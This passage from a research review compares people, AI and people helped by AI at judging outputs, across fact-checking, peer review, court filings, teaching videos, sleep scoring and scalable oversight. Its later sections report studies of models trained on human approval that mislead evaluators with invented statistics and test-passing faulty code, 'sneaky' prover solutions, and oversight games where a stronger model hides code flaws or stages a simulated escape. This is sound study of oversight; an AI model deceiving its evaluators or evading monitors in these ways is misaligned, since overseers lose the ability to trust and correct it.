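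Two points is about 38 sentences. In the test of ten conditions, evidence improved individual accuracy by 6 points. The same improvement in the majority vote would add about 17 correct answers on the 280 sentences, less than half the rise. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could be another reason for the high score.

The final round gives a rough idea of how much practice might matter. Practised raters without help brought the total to 90.3%, one point higher than first-round raters did. That is half the increase needed to reach 91.3%, though these raters had probably practised more than those in the evidence experiment. This round also included the only comparison between majority votes collected under similar conditions, in which evidence added 0.2 points.

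A different threshold may also explain some of the rise. The best threshold for majority votes with evidence was 0.70 rather than 0.62, so the 91.3% may include people's verdicts on more than 280 sentences. When the researchers used each group's best threshold in the final round, unaided raters reached 90.4% and raters with evidence reached 90.7%, still a difference of only about six sentences.

Evidence may still have helped. The score with evidence, 91.3%, was higher than any that unaided raters achieved, and evidence may help newcomers more than practised raters. To separate the effects of evidence and practice, the researchers would need to randomly assign new and practised raters to work with or without evidence at the same time, and collect the same number of votes on each sentence. The case for routing holds either way, because routing with unaided raters beat the AI both before and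 after the raters had practised.

### How the result compares with other experiments

Routing improved on the AI alone, whereas the review by Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Effect sizes below are in Hedges' *g*, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Earlier experiments, mostly not generative AI | Generative AI |
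|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges overlap, so the larger loss with generative AI may be due to chance. In the newer analysis, leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

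When people in the DeepMind study judged every sentence with the AI's help, the results followed the same pattern, with people doing better than unaided raters but worse than the AI alone. Routing instead uses people's verdicts only on sentences where they outperform the AI. In the earlier review, human-AI combinations tended to beat both people alone and AI alone under those conditions.

However, people who were more accurate than the AI did not always benefit from its help. The practised DeepMind raters were 13.6 points more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences, but the fullest display made them less accurate. They followed too many of the AI's wrong verdicts, which does not fit the hypothesis by Vaccaro and colleagues that people who are better than the AI at a task know when to overrule it.

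#### Dividing the work

In the earlier review, people and AI working together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options, as these fact-checkers did. When people created something, such as a text or an image, working together scored 0.19 higher than the better of the two alone, although that gain could be due to chance.

In more than 95% of the combinations in that review, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Usually both had worked out a full answer, so the person had to choose between two opinions. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain over the better partner was 0.22, but the range of uncertainty was −0.42 to 0.87, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

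The newer analysis gives more support to dividing the work. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, compared both with people alone and with the better partner. The DeepMind study divided the work in two ways. Routing gave people and the AI different sentences, and the evidence display had the AI search and the person judge. CriticGPT's reviewers, by contrast, edited a finished critique, and their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

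Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this link between dividing the work and better results may not be causal. The studies that divided the work also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many study features without correcting for the number of tests. These findings can also be unstable. For example, explanations made no significant difference in the earlier review but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the newer one.

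#### How reliable the averages are

The averages combine very different experiments. The earlier review covers experiments with doctors, students and crowd workers, and the outcomes range from accuracy to writing quality. More than 90% of the variation among its results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. An average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular task.

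Experiments with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. A preprint of the earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found signs of this in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. It found no such signs in the comparison with the better partner, where the loss stayed between −0.19 and −0.28 when the researchers left out any single experiment. The newer analysis likewise found that small experiments reported larger gains over people alone.

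The evidence is also limited because researchers seldom test the AI by itself. The newer analysis covers 451 experiments that compared people working with AI to people working alone, but only 54 of them also included a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The other experiments can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people added anything to what the AI could do by itself.

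AI agents did most of the newer analysis, from screening papers to extracting their results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company rechecked samples of the same size. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity test and call for larger independent ones.

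#### Feedback and practice

Besides the lack of feedback, Berger and colleagues criticise how little practice people had in the earlier review's experiments. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice trials, which gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

In their reanalysis, the value of explanations depended on whether people also received feedback. In the 24 results where participants saw the AI's explanations and then learned the right answers, combinations beat the better partner by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. In the 148 results where participants saw explanations without learning the answers, combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.31, and the range excluded zero. This comparison is again between different studies.

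A lack of feedback could explain why the DeepMind raters followed persuasive mistakes even after practice. Jain and colleagues describe immediate feedback on the introductory quiz but none on the sentences raters checked, so raters could have become better at searching and reading sources without learning how often the AI's verdicts were wrong. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies that had published results for each case and found that people learned to agree with a more accurate AI only when the experiment gave them useful signals about its accuracy. Testing the fullest display with feedback after each sentence would show whether raters can also learn when to overrule the AI.

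## Professional review of papers, court filings and teaching videos

The fact-checkers in the DeepMind study were crowd workers who had passed a short quiz. People with professional training might gain less from an AI's help, because they already find more of the errors. They might also be better at noticing when the AI is wrong. Six recent studies tested AI on scientific papers, court filings, teaching videos and sleep recordings, all of which trained people review. Only three measured how well people did with AI help. The others compared AI systems to people working without them, or tested AI systems alone.

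### Criticisms of scientific papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided humans with AI reviewers but did not test the two working together. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the papers' original peer reviews. Three AI agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same early manuscripts as the human reviewers. The agents could open supplementary files, run the papers' code and search the web, except for the publisher's own sites.

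Forty-five scientists from matching fields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms. They first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had at least some significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism met all three standards if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

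| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human on the combined measure was too large to be due to chance, while the other two models scored about the same as that human. All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human did. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, compared with one in 13 of the human's.

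The combined measure is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that meet all three standards, so reviewers score higher if they make only their strongest points. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. Across all the ratings, 544 criticisms by the top-rated humans met all three standards, compared with 259 by GPT-5.2. An author would have received about twice as many good criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, along with more weak ones.

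Kim and colleagues think the limit of five criticisms put the AI at a disadvantage. It could also have helped the AI, since a reviewer with a limit will leave out minor points. When they later raised the limit to 15 for GPT-5.4, the model made twice as many criticisms with no loss of quality, but an AI judge scored that test.

The scientists' overall opinions were also less favourable to the AI than the combined measure. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases.

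Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time. Because both called most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Random disagreement between the scientists would not create a gap between people and AI, but a shared attitude towards AI could. The AI criticisms were easy to recognise because they had a headed claim followed by quotations, and the scientists had to say which AI reviews matched the human ones. The official reviewers may also have had AI help, since more than half of the researchers in a survey that the paper cites had used AI tools when reviewing.

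#### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists' written comments describe 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A physicist replied that CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Whether such a criticism is mistaken depends on whether the field's custom is a good one, so some of the AI's "mistakes" may be disagreements about standards.

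Other mistakes were factual. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. In 37 comments, the scientists said that AI reviewers had reported something as missing when it was there. They also praised the AI for doing work that people skip. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and said that doing this regularly would take too much time.

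#### How much the AI reviewers repeated one another

To measure repetition, the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted a pair as a match if both criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs matched when AI wrote both reviews, compared with about 3% when humans wrote both.

Those figures exaggerate the contrast because the AI reviews were shorter. Two reviews that make the same four points produce 16 pairs of points, of which 4 match, or 25%. If they made the same nine points, 9 of 81 pairs would match, or 11%. By this rough calculation, two AI reviews shared more than 80% of their points and two human reviews shared about 30%, so the AI reviewers repeated one another about three times as much as people did, instead of six or seven times as much.

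One AI review contained 27% of the points in a given human review, about the same as a second human review (26%). Three AI reviews together contained 46%, less than the 61% expected if each had found an independent 27%. A second or third AI review therefore adds less than the first.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, but rated them highly significant less often than the criticisms that people had also made. An editor who added an AI review to the human ones would probably get some valid new points. The study does not show how much this would improve an editor's decisions or a reviewer's own report.

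#### An AI judge in place of the scientists

Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, an automatic version of their test, because repeating 469 hours of expert work for each new model would be expensive. An AI judge rates the criticisms on the same three standards. When two scientists had rated the same criticism, the AI judges the team tried agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

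Even so, the AI judge seems much more lenient than the scientists. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as meeting all three standards, compared with 60.0% in the scientists' ratings. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the two figures were close, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The automatic test used new reviews and 78 of the 82 papers, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Gemini. So GPT-5.4's score of 93.8% on the automatic test cannot be compared with the top-rated human's 48.2%.

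### A conference that gave every paper an AI review

A much larger trial collected opinions of AI reviews but did not check their criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation. The system produced all of them in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

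Authors and members of the conference's reviewing committee could then rate any review, human or AI, on nine questions, using a scale from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, the AI reviews did better than the human ones on six of the nine. The biggest difference, 0.67 points, was on identifying technical errors in the paper. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38). This matches the scientists' ratings of the *Nature* reviews, in which the AI raised more significant problems but was wrong more often.

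Nobody checked whether the errors that respondents said the AI had found were real. People chose whether to answer, and authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors also favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because the human reviews, unlike the AI reviews, came with scores that could get a paper rejected.

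The survey's only evidence on people helped by AI is their own reports. Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper and 55.6% said it had not. Nearly half thought it had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, and a similar share thought it had missed something a person would have caught. Biswas and colleagues did not measure whether the changed views led to better decisions.

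### A hundred errors in psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers, each altered to contain ten errors. The study included no human reviewers for comparison.

The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that they all missed were made by deleting something from the paper. In one case, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

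The test did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. Some of the other comments may describe real faults in the original papers, and some may be mistaken. The 11 systems in the results table made about 3,600 comments in total, so a person would have to sort through about 360 comments per paper, many of them duplicates, to benefit from the combined score of 93.

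Combining systems seems to have helped more here than in the *Nature* study, where AI reviewers mostly repeated one another. The five-point limit probably explains part of the difference, because models that agree on a paper's most important problems can still differ in their later comments. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit came from using different systems.

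The first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and Litvak made the later ones harder. The score of 71 therefore depends on how hard Litvak chose to make the test, and real papers may contain other kinds of errors. An AI judge decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only a sample of its decisions. There are no scores from psychologists to compare with, so 71 could be far above or below a good reviewer's score.

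### Court filings

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, scored all three evaluators on the same court cases. They worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on lawsuits over unpaid debts. If the person being sued does not respond, the company suing them can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Court staff must first check that the filing meets more than a dozen legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case.

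The reviewers in the experiment were 66 law students, not court staff. They had 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, gave a verdict on each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations from the filing. Students could open each quotation on the original page.

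The analysis covers 204 case reviews from each group. Together, these are about half of the 792 reviews that 66 people would produce at 12 cases each, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference. Other law students, three per case, had determined the correct answers using detailed guidelines.

The table gives accuracy on each requirement. The last column, calculated from the number of defects, is the score someone would get by approving every filing without reading it.

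| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Unaided | AI alone | Assisted | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and recent enough | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Balance owed is proven | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Ownership of the debt is proven | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
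| Debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Filing includes a sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Average | – | 88% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

The assistant reduced errors by 62% on the balance owed, 48% on the address and 47% on the date of last payment. The reductions on the other requirements could be due to chance. Students with the assistant were 24% to 34% faster on the five requirements where the time saving was statistically significant, whereas the developers and fact-checkers in earlier experiments saved no time. Checking a quotation on a highlighted page is probably much quicker than looking for a date in 55 pages of documents.

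The assisted students scored higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by 1 to 3 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. If the differences are real, this is a small case of complementarity. Even then, using the AI's verdicts alone would have produced most of the students' improvement over working unaided.

#### What the gain in accuracy consists of

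Approving every filing would have matched the assisted students' average accuracy and beaten the unaided students on every requirement. Only about 6% of the answers should have been "not satisfied", so accuracy mostly reflects how rarely a reviewer rejects something valid and is a poor guide to whether reviewers protect people from improper judgments.

By a rough calculation from the paper's precision and recall figures, students missed about 14 of 89 defects with the assistant and about 22 without it, and raised about 75 false alarms instead of 145. Nearly nine-tenths of the reduction in mistakes therefore came from fewer false alarms. Recall improved most on whether the sum requested matched the complaint, where assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects and unaided students caught 11. Assisted students also raised more false alarms on that requirement, so their accuracy on it hardly changed.

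The court's own record suggests that it rejects too few requests. Of the 92 requests for default judgment that the researchers examined, six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 for such defects. Unaided students rejected the request 8 of the 11 times they encountered a serious defect, and assisted students did so 9 times. The students had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff, so their better record does not mean they were more skilled. Giving court staff a checklist and a few extra minutes might help more than giving them the assistant.

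Students followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but they rejected most of its mistakes. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

### Teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience through universities in Taiwan. Unlike the students in the court study, who saw the AI's verdict before deciding, these reviewers gave their own ratings first. They rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings.

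The researchers planted errors by raising or lowering some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed its ratings. They analysed 26 planted errors that a viewer could identify from the video.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of those two points away from the original rating to 55% of those four points away. They also caught false praise somewhat more often than false criticism (51% compared with 40%).

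Experts who failed to object did not usually adopt the wrong rating. They changed their ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right. Of the changes made after a planted error, 17% moved towards it. Only about 11 of 312 ratings therefore moved towards the error, so the wrong advice did little direct harm. But the experts' reluctance to change their ratings also limited how much they could benefit from good advice.

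#### Whether the ratings improved

On the ratings that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's view. One researcher had set the reference after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, so it could favour experts who moved towards the AI. The improvement was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10 points, when measured against several versions of the experts' own consensus from before they saw the AI's view. No group rated the videos a second time without AI help, so some of the improvement may come from having another look.

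Whether the assisted experts did better than the AI also depends on the reference. The AI's ratings were closer to the researcher's reference, at 0.55 points away compared with 0.73 for the assisted experts. The assisted experts were closer to a consensus of the experts' first ratings, at 0.68 points away compared with 0.85 for the AI. These figures cover slightly different sets of ratings, and the experts helped to form the consensus. Dong and colleagues therefore have good evidence that seeing the AI's ratings brought the experts' ratings closer together, but weaker evidence that it made them more accurate.

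Some videos also required subject knowledge that the experts had not gained from teaching. The AI pointed out that a video on cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they did not know enough biology to judge it.

### Sleep recordings

The most experienced participants in any of these studies were eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years in the field. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), they marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. The AI was a specialised network, not a language model. One part of the study allows a comparison of the scorers alone, the AI alone and the scorers helped by the AI. In that part, the scorers marked two recordings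 by hand, then revised their marks while looking at the AI's suggestions.

| Compared with the experts' consensus | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided scorers | 51% | 69% | 57 |
| AI alone | 35% | 96% | 51 |
| Assisted scorers | 44% | 84% | 57 |

The AI helped the scorers find more arousals, but they also accepted many of its false alarms, so their overall score did not change. One cautious scorer found 86% of the arousals with the AI's help, up from 46%, but also raised 67 false alarms, up from 13. Scorers added many events after seeing the suggestions and rarely deleted any of their own.

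The assisted scorers were not significantly better than the AI alone. Six of the eight had a higher F1 than the AI, but the researchers had set the AI to avoid missing events, even if that meant more false alarms. They calculated that a stricter setting would have raised its F1 to 59, slightly above the assisted average. They chose this setting using the test recordings, so the AI might do a little worse with it on new ones.

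The abstract gives a more favourable result, that assisted experts and the AI both significantly outperformed unaided experts. Performance was measured against the labels used to train the AI, which favours the AI and anyone who accepts its suggestions. The improvement shows that the assisted experts moved towards one clinic's way of marking arousals, which may be useful to a clinic that wants consistency.

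The experts' consensus is also an uncertain standard. The scorers agreed only slightly more than by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The consensus also came from their unaided marks, which gave the unaided scores an advantage. Some of the "false alarms" that scorers accepted from the AI may have been real arousals that most of them had missed.

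### Whether expertise changes the effect of help

None of these experiments gave experts and novices the same task, so we can compare experts with crowd workers only across studies. The table covers the three experiments that measured people helped by AI.

| Study | Reviewers | When they saw the AI's view | Assisted compared with unaided | Assisted compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students with 80 minutes' training | Before deciding | 94% and 88% accuracy | Slightly higher, possibly by chance |
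| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | After deciding | Closer to the reference by 0.05 to 0.14 points | Depends on the reference |
| Kraft and colleagues | Professional sleep scorers | After deciding | No change in F1 | No significant difference |

The least experienced group gained the most, but the tasks and AI systems were too different for this to show that experience reduces the benefit. The court study suggests a simpler explanation, which is that experts can gain less from the same assistant if they start closer to the AI's level, whether or not they are better at using advice. Students gained 9 or 10 points on the two requirements where the AI's lead over unaided students was largest, and no more than 3 points on the two where it was smallest. This explanation also agrees with the earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which help improved people's scores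 but seldom raised them above those of a stronger AI.

Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from an AI's explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. That result may not apply to other kinds of help, such as the quotations in the court study.

The two most experienced groups responded differently to wrong advice. The teachers almost never moved their ratings towards a planted error, while the sleep scorers accepted many suggestions that the consensus did not support. Both groups made their own judgments before seeing the AI's, so the order of work cannot explain the difference. The kind of change may matter more, because revising a rating means admitting a mistake and adding an event to a list does not.

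The teachers failed to object to more than half of the planted ratings, although these were at least two points off and could be checked against the video. That record does not show that they would have done better than the DeepMind crowd workers, who saw the AI's own mistakes, with supporting evidence and reasoning, before forming a view. To separate the effect of expertise from these differences, researchers would have to give both groups the same AI mistakes in the same order.

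Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court, where many of the staff have handled hundreds of cases and had feedback from judges. It could show whether experienced reviewers gain as much as the law students did, and whether they become more or less willing to overrule the assistant over time. The staff usually spend four minutes on each case, which would make the comparison with the students harder, because people who have no time to search a filing themselves may benefit more from the assistant and be less able to check it.

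## Whether assistance keeps pace as generators improve

Most experiments with assisted humans tested them on one set of work, so they show whether help raised scores on that set, but not whether it slows the decline in people's scores as generators improve.

In an invented example, a person working alone finds 60% of one generator's errors but only 40% of its successor's. The table gives two possible results for the same person with an AI critic.

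| Share of errors found | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | 60% | 40% |
| Assisted human, if help only raises the level | 75% | 55% |
| Assisted human, if help also slows the fall | 75% | 70% |

If help only raises recall by a fixed amount, uplift stays at 15 points and recall falls by 20 points with or without help. The assisted person then has lower recall on the new generator's outputs than the unaided person had on the old one's. If each later generator lowers recall by another 20 points, the critic delays the decline by less than one generation. If help also slows the decline, uplift doubles to 30 points and assisted recall falls by only 5.

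A study that tested only the old generator would find an uplift of 15 points in both cases. A study that tested only the new one would find 15 or 30, but could not show whether assistance had slowed the fall in evaluators' performance or had always added that much.

Help can also determine whether the number of missed errors rises or falls as generators improve. Suppose the old generator makes 40 errors in 100 answers and the new one makes 25. An unaided person misses 16 of the old generator's errors and 15 of the new one's. If help raises the share of errors caught by the same amount for both generators, the number missed rises from 10 to about 11. If help also slows the fall in that share, the number missed drops from 10 to 7 or 8.

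To fill in such a table, researchers have to test people with and without help on at least two generators. Each of the main human studies fills in only part of it.

### Training a generator on approval

Wen and colleagues tested how well unaided people judge model outputs from before and after RLHF. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another small model wrote programs. The time-limited evaluators described earlier judged outputs for 250 questions from each task.

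The researchers tried two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the researchers rewarded passing a problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
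|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%, and their verdicts became worse than guessing. The approval figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after its training, so harder questions cannot explain the change. Evaluators also put in no less effort after the model's training, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

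Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, although the outputs were correct barely more often. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the model had improved.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained model's and sometimes included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, less than half the rate of the untrained model's more readable attempt.

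When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The damage therefore came from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study used small models and tight time limits. None of its evaluators had AI help, so it can't show whether help would have slowed the fall.

### Training a generator to be easy to check

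Developers can also try to slow the fall in evaluators' accuracy by changing the generator. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained OpenAI models on grade-school mathematics and gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately.

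This seems to conflict with the finding that rewarding correctness made models less misleading. The two studies used different models, tasks and time limits, so each result may hold in its own setting. A reward for the right answer does not discourage unreadable working, and a person with 45 seconds has little chance of following it.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a "prover", which writes solutions, against a much smaller "verifier", which scores how convincing they are. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. It is rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly when its role is "helpful", and for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly when its role is "sneaky". The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it learns to give low scores to the kinds of incorrect solutions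 that the previous verifier scored highly.

By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had trained partly on human-written mathematics. The model also solved substantially more problems than at the start, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid it by having one model solve a problem in any way it can and another rewrite the solution for readers.

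The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. Training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

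Sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to catch over the same rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A clear solution is therefore reassuring only if the model wrote it in its helpful role. The training also needs problems with known answers, which developers often lack for the work that is hardest to judge.

### Debate as a form of help

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Software marked which quotations came from the story. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

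| Help given | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories score about 89% or better on such questions, so judges who relied on a debate instead were nearly as accurate. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

Human judges were tested with debaters of only one strength. Khan and colleagues also built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models, using methods such as generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. When the judge heard from only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made it less accurate.

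In this test, debate helped more as the models improved, which is necessary for assistance to keep pace. But the paper's main results show this trend only for model judges.

The benefit also depended on hiding the story from the judge, but evaluators can usually read what they are judging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with model judges on nine tasks, and in six of them the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but on those six it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

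On the text-only tasks of this kind, GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement could be due to chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself. Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only a little, and the clearer gains came on tasks with hidden text. The DeepMind fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves, gained nothing from reading opposed arguments.

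The only evidence on whether stronger debaters help human judges more comes from comparing different studies. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Michael and others in which debate helped people when skilled humans argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues later found that debate did help people when GPT-4 Turbo argued, using the best of 16 attempts at each argument. Stronger debaters may explain the difference, but the studies also set up their debates differently.

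### How the gap in ability affects oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a game between a stronger model, called Houdini, and a weaker one, called the Guard. In this paper, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If *H* and *G* are the two ratings,

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

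The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal and a 9% chance when the Houdini is rated 400 points higher. The researchers then measured how fast each rating rises with a model's general ability, using the model's Chatbot Arena rating to represent that ability.

In debates on one set of factual questions, judges' ratings rose with the models' general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. The researchers had expected debaters' ratings to stay flat because debaters compete against each other. The flat ratings are encouraging for human judges, who do not improve with each new model and would fall behind if debaters' ratings rose.

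Results were less encouraging in a game where one player, Houdini, hides a flaw in a program and another, the Guard, inspects the code. As models got stronger, Houdini's rating rose steeply and the Guard's hardly rose. However, stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not better at hiding one that did, so this result is weak evidence that errors become harder to find.

Developers could also put models of intermediate strength between the weakest overseer and the strongest generator, so that each model oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose Guard and Houdini ratings both rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard is evenly matched with a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability. Direct oversight across that 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time. One intermediate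 model cuts the gap to 200 points at each step, where the Guard wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Three intermediate models give four easier steps, but the chance that all four succeed is only 52%.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game. The estimate was highest for debate, at 51.7%, followed by 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about identifying a hidden enemy, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. Even the debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing between two answers.

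These estimates come entirely from games between models. The hidden flaws in code were often obvious to people, so human Guards might have done much better at that game.

### Criticising the criticism

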